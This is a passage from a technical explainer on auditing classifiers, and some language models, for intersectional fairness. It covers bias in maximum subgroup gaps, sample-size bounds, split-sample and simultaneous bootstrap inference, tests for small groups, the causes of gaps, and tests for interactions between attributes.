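With 1,000 subgroups, the largest gap can easily reach about 30 points even when the classifier treats everyone alike. The values in the last two rows are somewhat too high because subgroups of this size must overlap once there are more than 100 of them. The row for 100 subgroups doesn't have this problem, and its gap of 22 points would already look like serious unfairness.

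The bias remains when some gaps are real. The estimated gap in the truly worst subgroup is, on average, at least as large as its true gap. The maximum is either that estimate or, when another subgroup ranks first by chance, a higher one. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved this for the largest deviation from average performance. They also simulated 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 equal groups. All six summary measures they tested overstated the true disparity, and the bias grew with the number of groups. A company that compared a model's disparities across 15 age groups and 40 languages could therefore conclude that language was the bigger problem when the true disparities were the same.

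The estimated gap is even noisier when a subgroup is split unevenly between demographic groups. If 90 of the 100 members belong to one group and 10 to the other, the standard error rises from 8 to 13 points. Adding more people from the larger group barely helps, because the 10 people alone contribute 12.6 points. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) therefore measures the data an audit needs by the size of the smaller group rather than the total.

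### How many people an audit needs

Kearns and colleagues showed in 2018 that a large enough sample gives accurate size-weighted gaps for every subgroup in a family at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to constant and logarithmic factors, the error in a sample of n people is at most:

√( ( (V_classifiers + V_subgroups) × log n + log(1/δ) ) / n )

Each V is a VC dimension, the measure of a family's richness introduced earlier. The bound includes the classifier term because it also covers a developer who picks the classifier using the same data. That term disappears if the auditor tests one fixed classifier on fresh records. To keep the error below ε, the sample has to grow roughly as V/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many people, and doubling the VC dimension takes twice as many.

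This bound is for the size-weighted gap. To recover the plain gap, the auditor divides by the subgroup's mass, which also divides the error by γ for subgroups at the minimum size. If the size-weighted gap is accurate to within 1 point and γ is 0.01, the plain gap is accurate only to within 100 points, which is too imprecise to be useful. Reducing that error to 1 point would take 1/γ² = 10,000 times as many people.

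The sample size actually needed is smaller, because the size-weighted gap has a smaller standard error for small subgroups. Suppose we compare a subgroup's error rate with the population's, again with 10,000 people and a 20% error rate. The standard error of the size-weighted gap is 0.2 points for a subgroup with half the population, but only 0.04 points for one with 1%. A bound that treats all subgroups alike must allow for the 0.2 points, which become 20 points when we divide by 0.01 to get the smaller subgroup's unweighted gap. The standard error of that unweighted gap is actually 0.04 / 0.01 = 4 points. The sample needs to grow only as 1/γ for a subgroup of mass γ, so an auditor should use a more specific bound for small subgroups if one is available.

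In 2025, Němeček and colleagues gave a version with explicit constants for Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, the difference between a subgroup's shares of two sets of people. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the true discrepancy exceeds the measured one by no more than:

4 × √( (2d + log(2/δ)) / 2N )

Here d is the number of yes-or-no attributes and N is the size of the smaller set. With 18 attributes and 95% confidence, the margin is 18 points when N is 10,000 and 1.8 points when N is a million. Doubling the attributes to 36 squares the number of combinations, from 387 million to about 150 quadrillion, but keeping the same margin takes only 1.9 times as many people. In an audit of errors, the smaller set is usually the people the classifier misclassified, so a sample of 10,000 with a 20% error rate gives N = 2,000 and a margin of 40 points.

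Such bounds are deliberately cautious, so for planning it is more useful to estimate how many people an auditor needs to have a good chance of detecting a real gap. Suppose the classifier misclassifies 30% of one demographic group in a subgroup and 20% of the other. For an 80% chance of detecting this gap, an auditor who tests one subgroup chosen in advance needs about 290 people from each group. An auditor who tests 1,000 subgroups, dividing a 5% risk of false alarm equally among them, needs about 890. Testing 1,000 subgroups instead of one therefore only about triples the required sample, but small subgroups require a much larger total sample. If the subgroup contains 1% of the population and splits evenly between the two demographic groups, the auditor needs about 58,000 people in total for the single test and 178,000 for the 1,000 tests.

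Martinez Matilla and Marecek (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Bias Detection with Subsampled Point-to-Subspace Distances*, test whether one subgroup's distribution matches the population's by checking a random selection of histogram bins. Their sample-size bound is on the number of bins to check, so it helps reduce computing time but does not tell an auditor how many people to sample.

### Searching one half and testing the other

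The simplest protection is to keep the records that choose the subgroup apart from the records that test it:

1. Set aside data that the developer did not use to train the classifier, and split it at random into two halves.
2. Search the first half with any method, and write down the worst subgroup and the direction of its gap.
3. Calculate the gap for that subgroup alone in the second half, with an ordinary confidence interval.

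The auditor didn't use the second half of the data to choose the subgroup, so the search doesn't bias the estimate from that half upward. This holds however many subgroups the auditor searched, and whether or not the search was exact. If the auditor tests five candidates on the second half, the test has to allow for five comparisons instead of thousands. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, recommend this approach for infinite families of subgroups, for example by growing a decision tree on one part of the data and testing its branches on the other.

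Splitting the sample makes the estimates from each half noisier. In the 10,000-person example, the subgroup has 50 members in each half, and the standard error rises from 8 to 11 points. A gap in the second half has to exceed about 22 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. This is still lower than the 32 points needed to stand out among 1,000 subgroups in the full sample.

But the search also has to pick the right subgroup. The largest of 1,000 chance gaps in the first half is typically about 38 points, so the search would usually pick a spurious gap over a real one of 25 points. A test on the second half would correctly reject the spurious gap, but the auditor would never test the real one. Splitting works best when the first half is large enough for real gaps to rank near the top. The auditor also gets only one attempt, because using the second half's results to guide a new search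 would bring the bias back.

### Bounds for every subgroup at once

The bootstrap, a standard way to measure uncertainty, draws many artificial samples from the real one, with replacement, and checks how much the result varies. It fails badly if we recalculate the largest gap in each artificial sample and report the middle 95% of the values, because resampling adds noise to the noise already in the data. In the example with 1,000 subgroups and no true gaps, the recalculated maximum would typically be around 38 points, even further from zero than the original 27.

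Lum and colleagues found the same failure when they measured the variance of accuracy across 100 groups of 50 people. When all groups had a true accuracy of 80%, none of 1,000 nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero. Subtracting the ordinary sampling noise from each bootstrap value did not help. Their "double-corrected" estimator also subtracts the noise that the bootstrap adds, and its intervals contained the true variance 99.7% of the time. On 1994 US census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by race and by age in the true positive rate of an income classifier, while the corrected ones included zero. The method corrects only the variance, so it doesn't give an interval for the worst gap.

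Cherian and Candès use the bootstrap differently. Instead of recalculating the maximum, they use it to learn how far the estimates stray from the truth, and then allow for that much error in every subgroup. Their basic measure is the difference between a subgroup's error rate and a target, such as the population's rate:

1. Calculate the difference for every subgroup in the real sample.
2. Draw an artificial sample of the same size, recalculate every difference, and subtract the original value to get each subgroup's deviation.
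3. Multiply each deviation by the subgroup's mass in the real sample and again by its mass in the artificial one, then divide by a scaling factor s(G). Keep the largest result over all subgroups.
4. Repeat several hundred times, and find the value t that 95% of these maxima do not exceed.
5. For every subgroup, report the lower bound: observed difference − t × s(G) / P(G)².

In large samples, the lower bounds are all correct at once with 95% probability, for any family with a finite VC dimension, so the auditor can pick the most alarming one without a further correction. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the tests as valid in finite samples, but the theorem covers only the limit as the sample grows.

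Step 3 multiplies by the mass because differences in tiny subgroups fluctuate so wildly that they would otherwise determine t for everyone. Without rescaling, s(G) is 1 and the margin is proportional to 1/P(G)². A subgroup with 1% of the population then has a margin 2,500 times as wide as one with half of it. The rescaled version uses:

s(G) = max(P(G), p)^1.5 × standard deviation of the individual errors

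For subgroups larger than the threshold p, which Cherian and Candès set at 1%, the margin is now proportional to 1/√P(G), as in an ordinary confidence interval. The margin for the 1% subgroup is only 7 times as wide as the margin for the subgroup with half the population. Below p, the margin still widens quickly. Rescaling also makes the margins somewhat wider for the largest subgroups.

They tested both versions on simulated data in which a model's errors grew with one feature. The subgroups were ranges of that feature, and the aim was to prove that the average squared error in a range was below 0.5. The nominal coverage was 90%.

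| Sample size | All bounds correct, unscaled | All bounds correct, rescaled | Good ranges certified, unscaled | Good ranges certified, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 84% | 4% | 15% |
| 400 | 86% | 84.5% | 15% | 43% |
| 1,600 | 90.5% | 88% | 38% | 74% |

Rescaling roughly doubled the share of good ranges certified at the largest sample size and more than tripled it at the smallest. Coverage was 84% instead of 90%, so at least one bound was wrong in 16% of trials instead of 10%. Cherian and Candès call this shortfall minimal, but an auditor with a few hundred records should set a higher nominal level than they need.

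The same method gives upper bounds and two-sided intervals. To bound a racial gap inside a subgroup, the auditor can treat the subgroup's Black members and its other members as separate subgroups and combine their intervals. If the error rate at a bank branch is between 30% and 50% for Black applicants and between 8% and 22% for others, the gap is between 8 and 42 percentage points. This range is cautious, because the two rates are unlikely to be at opposite extremes at the same time.

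For auditors who want a list of likely problems, Cherian and Candès offer a less strict procedure called flagging, which limits the false discovery rate (the expected share of flags that are wrong) instead of the chance of any mistake. The auditor calculates a p-value for each subgroup, which is the probability of so large an excess arising by chance, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With 50 subgroups and a 10% limit, the auditor finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × 0.002, then flags the first k subgroups.

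They applied it to the COMPAS scores of 6,781 defendants, looking for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate more than 5 percentage points above average. It flagged nearly every subgroup of defendants under 25. Among African-American defendants, the excess false positives were concentrated in the younger ones.

### Estimating the error of the worst subgroup

Li and colleagues, who measure only the error of the worst subgroup, estimate it by predicting each person's loss and then checking the predictions on other people:

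1. Divide the records into several parts, called folds, and set one aside.
2. On the remaining folds, train a second model to predict the loss, and find the cutoff above which the worst share γ of its predictions lie.
3. On the fold set aside, calculate the average prediction in the worst share γ, using the dual formula for a tail average.
4. Correct the result by adding 1/γ times the fold's average of (actual loss − predicted loss), counting people below the cutoff as zero.
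5. Repeat with each fold in turn and average the results.

Suppose a fold has 1,000 people and γ is 0.1. The second model predicts an average error rate of 40% for the worst 100, but the classifier misclassifies only 34 of them. The correction of −6 points lowers the estimate to 34%. This is essentially the observed error rate in a subgroup chosen using other people's data, so it avoids the bias of searching and measuring on the same records. The 2021 version of the method lacked step 4 and would have given 40%.

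The 95% confidence interval is the estimate ± 1.96 × σ/√n, where σ comes from the variation in the predictions and in the corrections. It is valid in large samples if the second model's predictions approach the true average losses faster than n^(−1/3). The auditor can't fully check this condition, and the whole interval may be too low if the second model misses a badly served subgroup.

Li and colleagues (2024) applied the method to models that predict warfarin doses for 4,788 patients. For the worst 5% of patients, the squared error was up to six times the average. Simple linear regression did about as well as three alternatives, including random forests, even for these patients. The error bars show variation across 50 random seeds, so they reflect random choices in the procedure, not the uncertainty from having only 4,788 patients.

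A second experiment tested whether the estimate helps in choosing a model. Four classifiers of satellite photographs had similar accuracy, about 60%, on images from 2003–2013. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but a classifier built on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, did best on the worst-subgroup estimates. On images from 2016–2018, the CLIP-based classifier had the lowest loss overall. For Africa, where all four did worst, its loss was 3.08, compared with 4.46 to 5.61 for the others.

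### What each result certifies

An auditor may want to prove that a gap exists or that no large gap exists, and the two claims usually require different evidence.

| Result | What it certifies |
|---|---|
| A large gap from a search, measured on the same records | Neither |
| A significant gap in the second half of a split sample | A gap exists in that subgroup |
| No significant gap in the second half | Neither |
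| A simultaneous lower bound on a subgroup's gap above zero | A gap of at least that size exists |
| Simultaneous upper bounds on the size of every gap, all below a tolerance | No subgroup in the family has a gap above the tolerance |
| A list of flagged subgroups | Most flags are probably right, but any one may be wrong |
| Li and colleagues' interval | Neither, since it measures error and not a gap |

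Proving that no large gap exists is harder, because every subgroup needs enough data. A single subgroup with a wide confidence interval prevents the conclusion, so the auditor has to set a minimum subgroup size or accept a weak guarantee for small subgroups. Cherian and Candès give an example of such a proof for a model that predicts a range of values meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. They used 4,000 records to check 1,275 intervals of the model's input feature. They concluded with 95% confidence that the predicted range contains the right answer at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% of the time in every interval of length 2.

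### Groups with very few people

The normal approximation behind most of these calculations is unreliable for very small groups. If a classifier makes no mistakes on five people, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the true error rate could be well above zero. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, choose the method based on the number of approved and refused people inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use the normal approximation. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all possible approval rates as equally likely, updates on the counts, and draws thousands of plausible values for the difference between the two groups' rates. The test reports a disparity if the middle 95% of these values excludes zero.

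Suppose a bank refuses 30% of all applicants and 6 of the 10 in some group. The plausible refusal rates for the group run from about 31% to 83%, which narrowly excludes 30%, so the test detects a disparity. If the bank refused 40% of all applicants, it would take 8 refusals in the group to detect one, and at 50% it would take 9. If the bank refused 90%, the test could not detect a disadvantage in any group of fewer than 35 people, even if the bank refused all of them. Ferrara and colleagues extend the theory to other measures, including error rates.

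These thresholds apply to one group that the auditor named in advance. If the auditor tests 1,000 groups and divides the 5% risk of a false alarm among them, a group of 10 at the bank that refuses 30% reaches the threshold only if the bank refuses all 10.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses these intervals to compute a score called the significant excess. The score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or 0 if the interval contains zero. A gap of 15 points with an interval from 4 to 26 scores 4, and the same gap with an interval from −2 to 32 scores 0. A noisy gap therefore counts less than a well-established one of the same size. But a score of 0 can mean either that the classifier treats the group equally or that there is too little data to tell, so an auditor should publish the interval too.

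The choice of test also affects what an audit can detect. In simulations with 500 people, Debelak compared two tests for differences in a model's loss. A permutation test, which shuffles the records to estimate how large a difference chance would produce, had low power whether one group made up 10% or 50% of the sample. A fluctuation test, which checks for systematic drift in the losses when people are sorted by a feature, still had high power when the smaller group was 20%.

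Another response to sparse data is pooling, which combines a small group's own error rate with the average for related groups:

pooled rate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × average rate of related groups

w = T / (T + V)

T is the variance of the true error rates across the related groups, and V is the sampling variance of the group's own rate. Lum and colleagues' corrected variance is one way to estimate T. Suppose the related groups have an average error rate of 20%, their true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and a classifier misclassifies 3 of 10 Black women over 60. Then T is 0.0025, V is about 0.016 and w is 0.14, so the pooled rate is 21%, compared with an observed rate of 30%. With 300 mistakes among 1,000 women, w would be 0.94 and the pooled rate would be 29%.

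Pooling gives more accurate rates on average, but it assumes that the small group resembles the others, which is what an intersectional audit is supposed to check. At the bank that refuses every Black woman, a model that estimated Black women's error rate from the rates for Black applicants and for women would give 50% instead of 100%. A pooled rate is a good guide to where to collect more data, but it is weak evidence that a particular small group is treated fairly. If the classifier has not changed, the auditor can instead get more data on the group itself by combining several years of records.

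## Finding out what causes a gap

Once an auditor has shown that a gap is more than chance, whoever runs the classifier has to choose a fix that suits the cause. The group may have more cases that anyone would find hard to judge, or its members may have different outcomes from other people with the same recorded features. For a group defined by several sensitive attributes, such as Black women, the auditor also has to work out whether its members face a separate disadvantage for each attribute or one that arises only from the combination.

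### A different mix of cases

Two groups can have different error rates even when a bank judges similar applicants alike, as the earlier example of long and short credit histories showed. Suppose the bank's classifier is wrong about 10% of applicants with long histories and 30% of those with short ones, and 80% of group s have short histories, compared with 20% of everyone else. The error rate is then 26% for group s and 14% for the others, a gap of 12 percentage points. A gap like this comes from composition, the mix of easy and hard cases in each group, and it disappears when the auditor compares people with the same features.

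Pfohl, Harris and colleagues turn this idea into a test in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025). They reweight the whole population so that its features match one group's, then compare the reweighted population's error rate with the group's own. In the bank example, both rates are 26%, so composition explains the whole gap.

The test can understate other causes when the group makes up most of the hard cases. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and the bank is wrong about 40% of the applicants with short histories in group s but still 30% of those in the other group. The error rate is then 34% for group s and 32.4% for the reweighted population, a difference of 1.6 points, because 80% of the applicants with short histories belong to group s. Gitiaux and Rangwala's auditor avoids this problem by comparing the two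 groups directly. If we reweight only the other group to match group s, its error rate is 26%, and the difference is 8 points.

Pfohl and colleagues applied their test to US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. The recorded features explained much of the difference in performance between groups when a model predicted whether people earned over $50,000, but generally did not when it predicted who had public health insurance. Adding each person's race or ethnicity to the model's inputs improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that outcomes differed between groups even among people with the same recorded features.

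The mix of cases can also matter much more in one subgroup than on average. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests whether any subgroup with at least 5% of the population loses accuracy because of its mix of features or because its outcomes differ. In one example, a toxic-comment classifier was 1.3% less accurate on comments mentioning women. The test found a subgroup in which accuracy fell by more than 5% because of the mix of comments (p = 0.00). It found no evidence of a drop from differing outcomes (p = 0.83), but this does not rule one out.

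A gap caused by a group's composition can still be unfair. Applicants with short credit histories may be hard to judge only because the bank built a poor model or collected little data on them. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their test can't detect this, because even a very bad classifier passes if it is equally bad for similar people in every group.

One way to find out what causes a gap is to try a second model. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) compares two models that predict income from census records. Among people without a PhD who had medium to high capital gains, logistic regression misclassified 20% and a more flexible model misclassified 3%, so most of logistic regression's mistakes in this group were avoidable.

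Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error rate into three parts. Noise is the error that would remain with the best possible classifier for the recorded features. Bias, in the statistical sense, is systematic error, for example from a model that is too simple. Variance is error that comes from the accidents of a limited training sample. The gap is then:

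gap = | difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance |

Suppose group s's 26% error rate consists of 14 points of noise, 4 of bias and 8 of variance, and the others' 14% rate consists of 10, 2 and 2. More training data could then remove up to 6 of the 12 points, and a better model another 2. The remaining 4 come from noise. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no classifier can have an expected gap of zero unless it gets additional information or makes avoidable mistakes. The bank would need a new feature that predicts repayment for people with short histories, such as their record of paying rent.

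The mix of credit histories may also result from discrimination. If members of group s have short histories because banks used to refuse them loans, an audit that adjusts for credit history treats the effect of past discrimination as an innocent explanation for the gap. An auditor should therefore also report the unadjusted gap of 12 points.

### Different outcomes for people with the same features

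Two groups can also repay at different rates even when their members have the same recorded features. Vasquez and colleagues measure this difference with a risk score:

r(x) = | P(Y = 1 given X = x, S = s) − P(Y = 1 given X = x, S ≠ s) |

Here the positive label, Y = 1, means that the applicant would repay. The score depends only on the data, so an auditor can estimate it before anyone builds a classifier.

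Their first theorem is that any deterministic classifier that ignores S has an error gap of exactly r(x) among people with features x. Such a classifier has to give all these people the same answer. For example, if 80% of those in group s would repay and 60% of the others would, r(x) is 0.2.

| Decision for everyone with features x | Errors, group s | Errors, others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
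| Refuse | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

In general, let a and b be the two repayment rates. If the bank approves everyone, the error rates are 1 − a and 1 − b. If it refuses everyone, they are a and b. Either way, the error rates differ by |a − b| = r(x). The choice of classifier affects only which group has the higher error rate.

The bank's choice of whom to approve can make gaps cancel in the totals. Suppose two types of applicant each make up half of both groups, and group s repays 20 points more often within each type. If the bank approves one type and refuses the other, group s has an error rate 20 points lower among approved applicants and 20 points higher among refused ones, so the aggregate gap is zero. The worst-subgroup gap is still 20 points for any minimum mass γ up to one half.

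A classifier can shrink the gap at x by deciding partly at random. If it approves people with features x with probability p, the same algebra gives a gap of |2p − 1| × r(x). A coin toss (p = 1/2) removes the gap, but it misclassifies about half of the people with features x in each group.

A high risk score can have several causes. The records may lack a feature that differs between the groups, such as family savings, and adding it may lower the score. The labels may also be biased. For example, if police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, arrest records will show more reoffending in that group. Correcting this requires better labels, because a classifier that fits the existing ones more closely will also reproduce their bias more closely.

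If the labels are sound and no further features are available, the classifier can use S itself. In simulations, Pfohl and colleagues found that this generally improved predictions when outcomes differed between groups with the same features, unless the features already revealed the group. Vasquez and colleagues, however, do not allow the classifier to use S.

### From individual risk to group gaps

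The second theorem gives an upper limit on the aggregate gap of any classifier that ignores S:

aggregate gap ≤ ½ × mean risk in group s + ½ × mean risk among the others + TV

TV is the total variation distance introduced earlier, which measures how much the two groups' features differ. If the groups' features are similar and risk scores are low, no such classifier can have a large aggregate gap.

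The printed proof omits a term, the difference between the shares of each group that the classifier refuses. Its last step also uses an integral that is twice the standard total variation distance (TV). The bound still holds with the standard distance. At each x, the average of the two groups' error rates is between 0 and 1, so a difference in mix can change its mean by at most TV. The rest of the gap comes from differences between people with the same features, and the first theorem limits those to r(x).

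In the composition example, TV is 0.6, so the TV term alone allows a gap of up to 60 points, while the actual gap is 12. An auditor who knows the classifier's error rates can tighten the bound by multiplying TV by the range of the averaged error rates. Here they run from 10% to 30%, a range of 20 points, so the bound becomes 0.6 × 20 = 12 points.

The third theorem gives a lower limit on the worst-subgroup gap. It applies if there is a subset G that meets these conditions:

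- G has a mass greater than γ.
- Both demographic groups have the same distribution of features within G.
- At every x in G, group s has the higher rate of positive labels.
- The classifier ignores S, and its probability of a positive answer is above some level m > ½ everywhere in G.

Vasquez and colleagues prove that the worst-subgroup gap is then more than a positive constant times the mean risk score in G. The formula for random decisions gives a value for the constant. The gap at each x is at least (2m − 1) × r(x), and these gaps all have the same sign, so the gap in G is at least 2m − 1 times the mean risk. If the classifier approves each person in G with a probability of at least 0.9, the constant is 0.8, and a mean risk of 25 points guarantees a gap of at least 20 points. By symmetry, the same is true if it refuses each person in G with a probability of at least 0.9.

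The conditions prevent gaps from cancelling. Without them, the classifier could approve some people in G and refuse others, group s could repay more often at some x and less often elsewhere, or a difference in mix could offset the difference in outcomes. When a subset fails one of the middle two conditions, the auditor may still find a smaller subset inside it that meets them all and has mass above γ.

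### Estimating the risk score

As with the signed gap δ(x), the auditor has to estimate r(x) from people whose features are merely similar. Vasquez and colleagues do this with a method called FORESEE, which uses many decision trees:

1. Train each tree on a random sample of the records and a random selection of the features.
2. Keep only the trees that predict the label well enough.
3. Find the leaf (the final branch) of each tree that a person with features x falls into.
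4. In each leaf, calculate the absolute difference between the tree's error rates for the two demographic groups.
5. Average these differences over all the trees.

A tree gives everyone in a leaf the same prediction, so by the first theorem the difference in error rates within the leaf equals the difference in outcomes.

In 20 simulations of 5,000 people each, where the true risk score was known, FORESEE's average estimate matched that score almost everywhere. The alternative, Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), estimated the rate of positive labels for each group and took the difference. Its scores were too high where the true risk was low and too low where it was high.

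The tests on real data used three datasets. Adult has about 48,800 census records; S is gender and the label is an income above $50,000. COMPAS has records on 7,214 defendants; S is African-American identity and the label is reoffending within two years. The third dataset covers 4,706 students at a Latin American university; S is gender and the label is dropping out within two years. The researchers trained four ordinary classifiers on each dataset and split people into high and low risk, using a cutoff of 0.5 for Adult and COMPAS and 0.06 for the students. The table shows the gap in equal opportunity (true positive rates), in percentage points.

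| Classifier | Adult: high risk | Adult: low risk | Students: high risk | Students: low risk | COMPAS: high risk | COMPAS: low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 49.6 | 0.3 | 50.0 | 9.7 | 29.1 | 16.4 |
| Random forest | 24.6 | 2.6 | 33.6 | 17.3 | 30.6 | 7.7 |
| Nearest neighbors | 23.1 | 5.0 | 22.7 | 4.3 | 32.0 | 5.7 |
| Support vector machine | 24.5 | 0.9 | 14.5 | 9.6 | 28.7 | 9.1 |

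The gap was larger for high-risk people in all 12 comparisons. In Adult, high-risk people were typically older, worked long hours, and were or had been married. Among the students, those at high risk had low grades and more academic warnings.

The results for other measures were weaker. Vasquez and colleagues write that all three of their fairness metrics were higher for the high-risk group, but in their figures for the students, the gap in demographic parity was smaller for that group with both the random forest (4.7 points against 6.3) and the support vector machine (3.1 against 5.4). In COMPAS, logistic regression had almost the same gap in equalized odds for both risk levels. The tests show that the score is a useful warning sign, but they don't directly check the theorems, which cover the misclassification gap rather than any of these three metrics.

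### Why the scores may be too high

FORESEE gave nearly every defendant in COMPAS a score above about 0.4. Vasquez and colleagues take this as further evidence that the dataset is unsuitable for training automated decision systems, but the method may be partly responsible for these scores.

Some leaves contain members of only one group, so there is no second error rate to compare. FORESEE pessimistically assigns the missing group the highest error rate. If that means 100%, a leaf where the tree misclassifies a third of the people present scores 0.67. If 60% of a defendant's leaves were like this, the defendant would score 0.4 even if the other leaves showed no difference. Vasquez and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may overstate the risk, but consider it good enough given their results.

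Small leaves create a second upward bias, because FORESEE takes the absolute value of the difference between the groups' error rates in each leaf before averaging. If a leaf has ten people from each group and the true error rate is 30% for both, chance alone produces an average absolute difference of about 16 percentage points. Averaging over more trees doesn't remove this bias, since every difference counts as positive. The BART estimate averages the signed differences first, so chance errors can partly cancel.

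The simulation tested neither problem. Both groups were present throughout the feature space, and the difference in outcomes always ran in the same direction.

An auditor can check a high score by adding S to a classifier's inputs. Suppose 70% of African-American defendants with a certain record reoffend, 30% of other defendants with the same record do, and the two groups are equally large. A classifier that ignores race can be right about only half of these people, while one that uses race can be right about 70% of them. If differences of 40 points are as common as the COMPAS scores suggest, adding race should make predictions much more accurate. If it doesn't, the scores are probably too high.

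Xu and Vreeken's method, DiffSub, deals with missing groups by design. It searches for a subgroup G with a high value of:

(√(share of group s in G × share of the others in G))^k × difference in outcomes − λ × covariate dependence

If G contains nobody from one of the groups, the first part is zero, so the search can't select G. The exponent k controls how strongly the search favors large subgroups. Covariate dependence measures how much outcomes still vary with the features inside G, and λ sets the penalty for it.

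The penalty makes the search less likely to report gaps caused by composition. To audit errors, we can use "misclassified" as the outcome. In the example of short and long credit histories, the whole population has a gap of 12 points but is penalized because errors depend on credit history. Within each type of history, there is no gap and no penalty. On a benchmark with partly simulated medical data, the method's error in estimating treatment effects was 1.73 with the penalty and 3.77 without it.

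If the covariate dependence is zero, differences in the recorded features can't explain the gap in G. Xu and Vreeken show that the gap then measures the direct effect of group membership, but only if the features capture every relevant cause. They recommend treating the subgroups as hypotheses. When the two groups barely overlap in the feature space, no method can do much better, because there are too few similar people to compare. Pfohl and colleagues note that controlling for features in that case appears to explain any gap, whatever its real cause.

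### Disadvantages that add up and disadvantages that interact

A classifier may do badly on Black women because it does somewhat worse on Black people and somewhat worse on women, or because of something specific to Black women. An audit that checks race and gender separately can give the same results in both cases, even when all four combinations of race and gender are the same size.

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Racial gap among men | Racial gap among women |
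|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 5% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 5 points |
| Interaction | 5% | 5% | 5% | 15% | 0 points | 10 points |

In both rows, the aggregate gap is 5 points for race and 5 points for gender, and the error rate for Black women is 15%. To tell the rows apart, we can calculate how far Black women's error rate is from what the separate effects predict. With BW, BM, WW and WM for the four error rates:

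interaction = BW − BM − WW + WM

This is 0 in the first row and 10 points in the second. It also equals the racial gap among women minus the racial gap among men. For the Microsoft face classifier that Buolamwini and Gebru tested, it is 19.1 − 6.0 = 13.1 points.

The worst-subgroup gap is therefore sensitive to interactions. If the effects of race and other features simply add, and both races have the same mix of features, the racial gap in every subgroup equals the aggregate gap. A worst-subgroup gap well above the aggregate gap shows that the effect of race depends on other features.

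Measures that compare a subgroup with the whole population don't distinguish separate effects from an interaction. In the first row, Black women's error rate is 5 points above average even though there is no interaction. In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, Kanubala and Valera (2025) tested four subgroup metrics on artificial loan data. Two of them, including Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted gap, compare each subgroup with the whole population, and the other two compare subgroups with one another. All four rose when either the separate effects or the interaction got stronger, so a high value could come from either.

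They also report that the metrics responded more strongly to separate effects. That comparison is less convincing, because it depends on how strong the researchers made each kind of bias. In their dataset for pure interaction, they lowered approvals only for Black women. This also lowers the average for women and for Black people, so the dataset doesn't meet their own definition of an interaction without separate effects.

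Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale. If the four error rates are 2%, 4%, 4% and 8%, the interaction in differences is 8 − 4 − 4 + 2 = 2 percentage points. But each attribute doubles the error rate, so there is no interaction in ratios. An auditor should choose the scale before looking at the results.

If race and gender affect the error rate separately, the developers should look for what makes the classifier worse for Black people and what makes it worse for women, and fixing either will help Black women. If they interact, the developers need to study Black women in particular. For example, a training set might contain plenty of Black men and white women but very few Black women, and then collecting more data on Black people in general might not fix the problem.

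### Testing for interactions in language models

Two audits from late 2026 examined combinations of attributes in language models. An auditor can change one word in a prompt and see whether the model's answer changes, which is rarely possible with records of real people.

*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took existing test questions that mention one sensitive attribute and added others. For example, it changed "a man and a woman" to "an Asian man and an Asian woman". This produced 479,066 new questions, each paired with its original. The paper tested ten models, which newer ones have since replaced.

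Average scores hid many changes in individual answers. In one task, models judge whether a text contains bias. When the researchers added "Black" to questions about gender, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.64. But 34% of its correct answers became wrong, while 44% of its wrong answers became correct. Adding "white" lowered the score to 0.35. To check whether any extra word would have such effects, the researchers added "standing" to questions in another task. Averaged over five models, F1 changed by −0.01 with "standing", +0.02 with "white" and +0.10 with "Black".

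These pairs show that adding an attribute matters, but they don't show that attributes interact. The word "Black" might have the same effect whether or not the question mentions gender. To find out, the auditor needs to know what result to expect from the separate effects alone.

In *LLM GerryMandering*, an audit from November, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) provide such a baseline. They wrote descriptions of 10,000 imaginary Indian people, varying gender identity, age, sexual orientation, social class, caste and religion. They had 13 open language models rate each person on 82 questionnaire items about personality and mental health, and tested 738 pairs of attribute values, such as "transgender and queer".

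Many earlier audits flag a pair of attributes if its ratings are further from a reference point than those for either attribute alone. Rahul and colleagues show that separate effects can easily satisfy this rule. If a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression, adding the two effects puts Muslim women √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference. The rule flags them because 5 is more than 4, although the two attributes don't interact.

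Their own test works as follows:

1. Fit a regression that predicts each person's ratings as the sum of separate effects, one for each attribute value.
2. For each pair, average the differences between the actual and predicted ratings. The size of this average difference, across all the ratings together, is the pair's score.
3. Create 2,000 artificial datasets without interactions by keeping each prediction and randomly flipping the sign of each person's difference from it. Refit the regression and recalculate every score.
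4. Put the scores on a common scale, since small groups vary more, and flag a pair only if its score exceeds the largest score in 95% of the artificial datasets.

They compared the two methods on synthetic data where they knew which pairs interacted, and then on the models' real answers.

| | Earlier rule | Additive test |
|---|---|---|
| False flags per dataset with no interactions | 66.1 | 0.09 |
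| Share of planted interactions found | 32% | 84% |
| Share of 738 pairs flagged in real answers | 7.1% | 3.0% |

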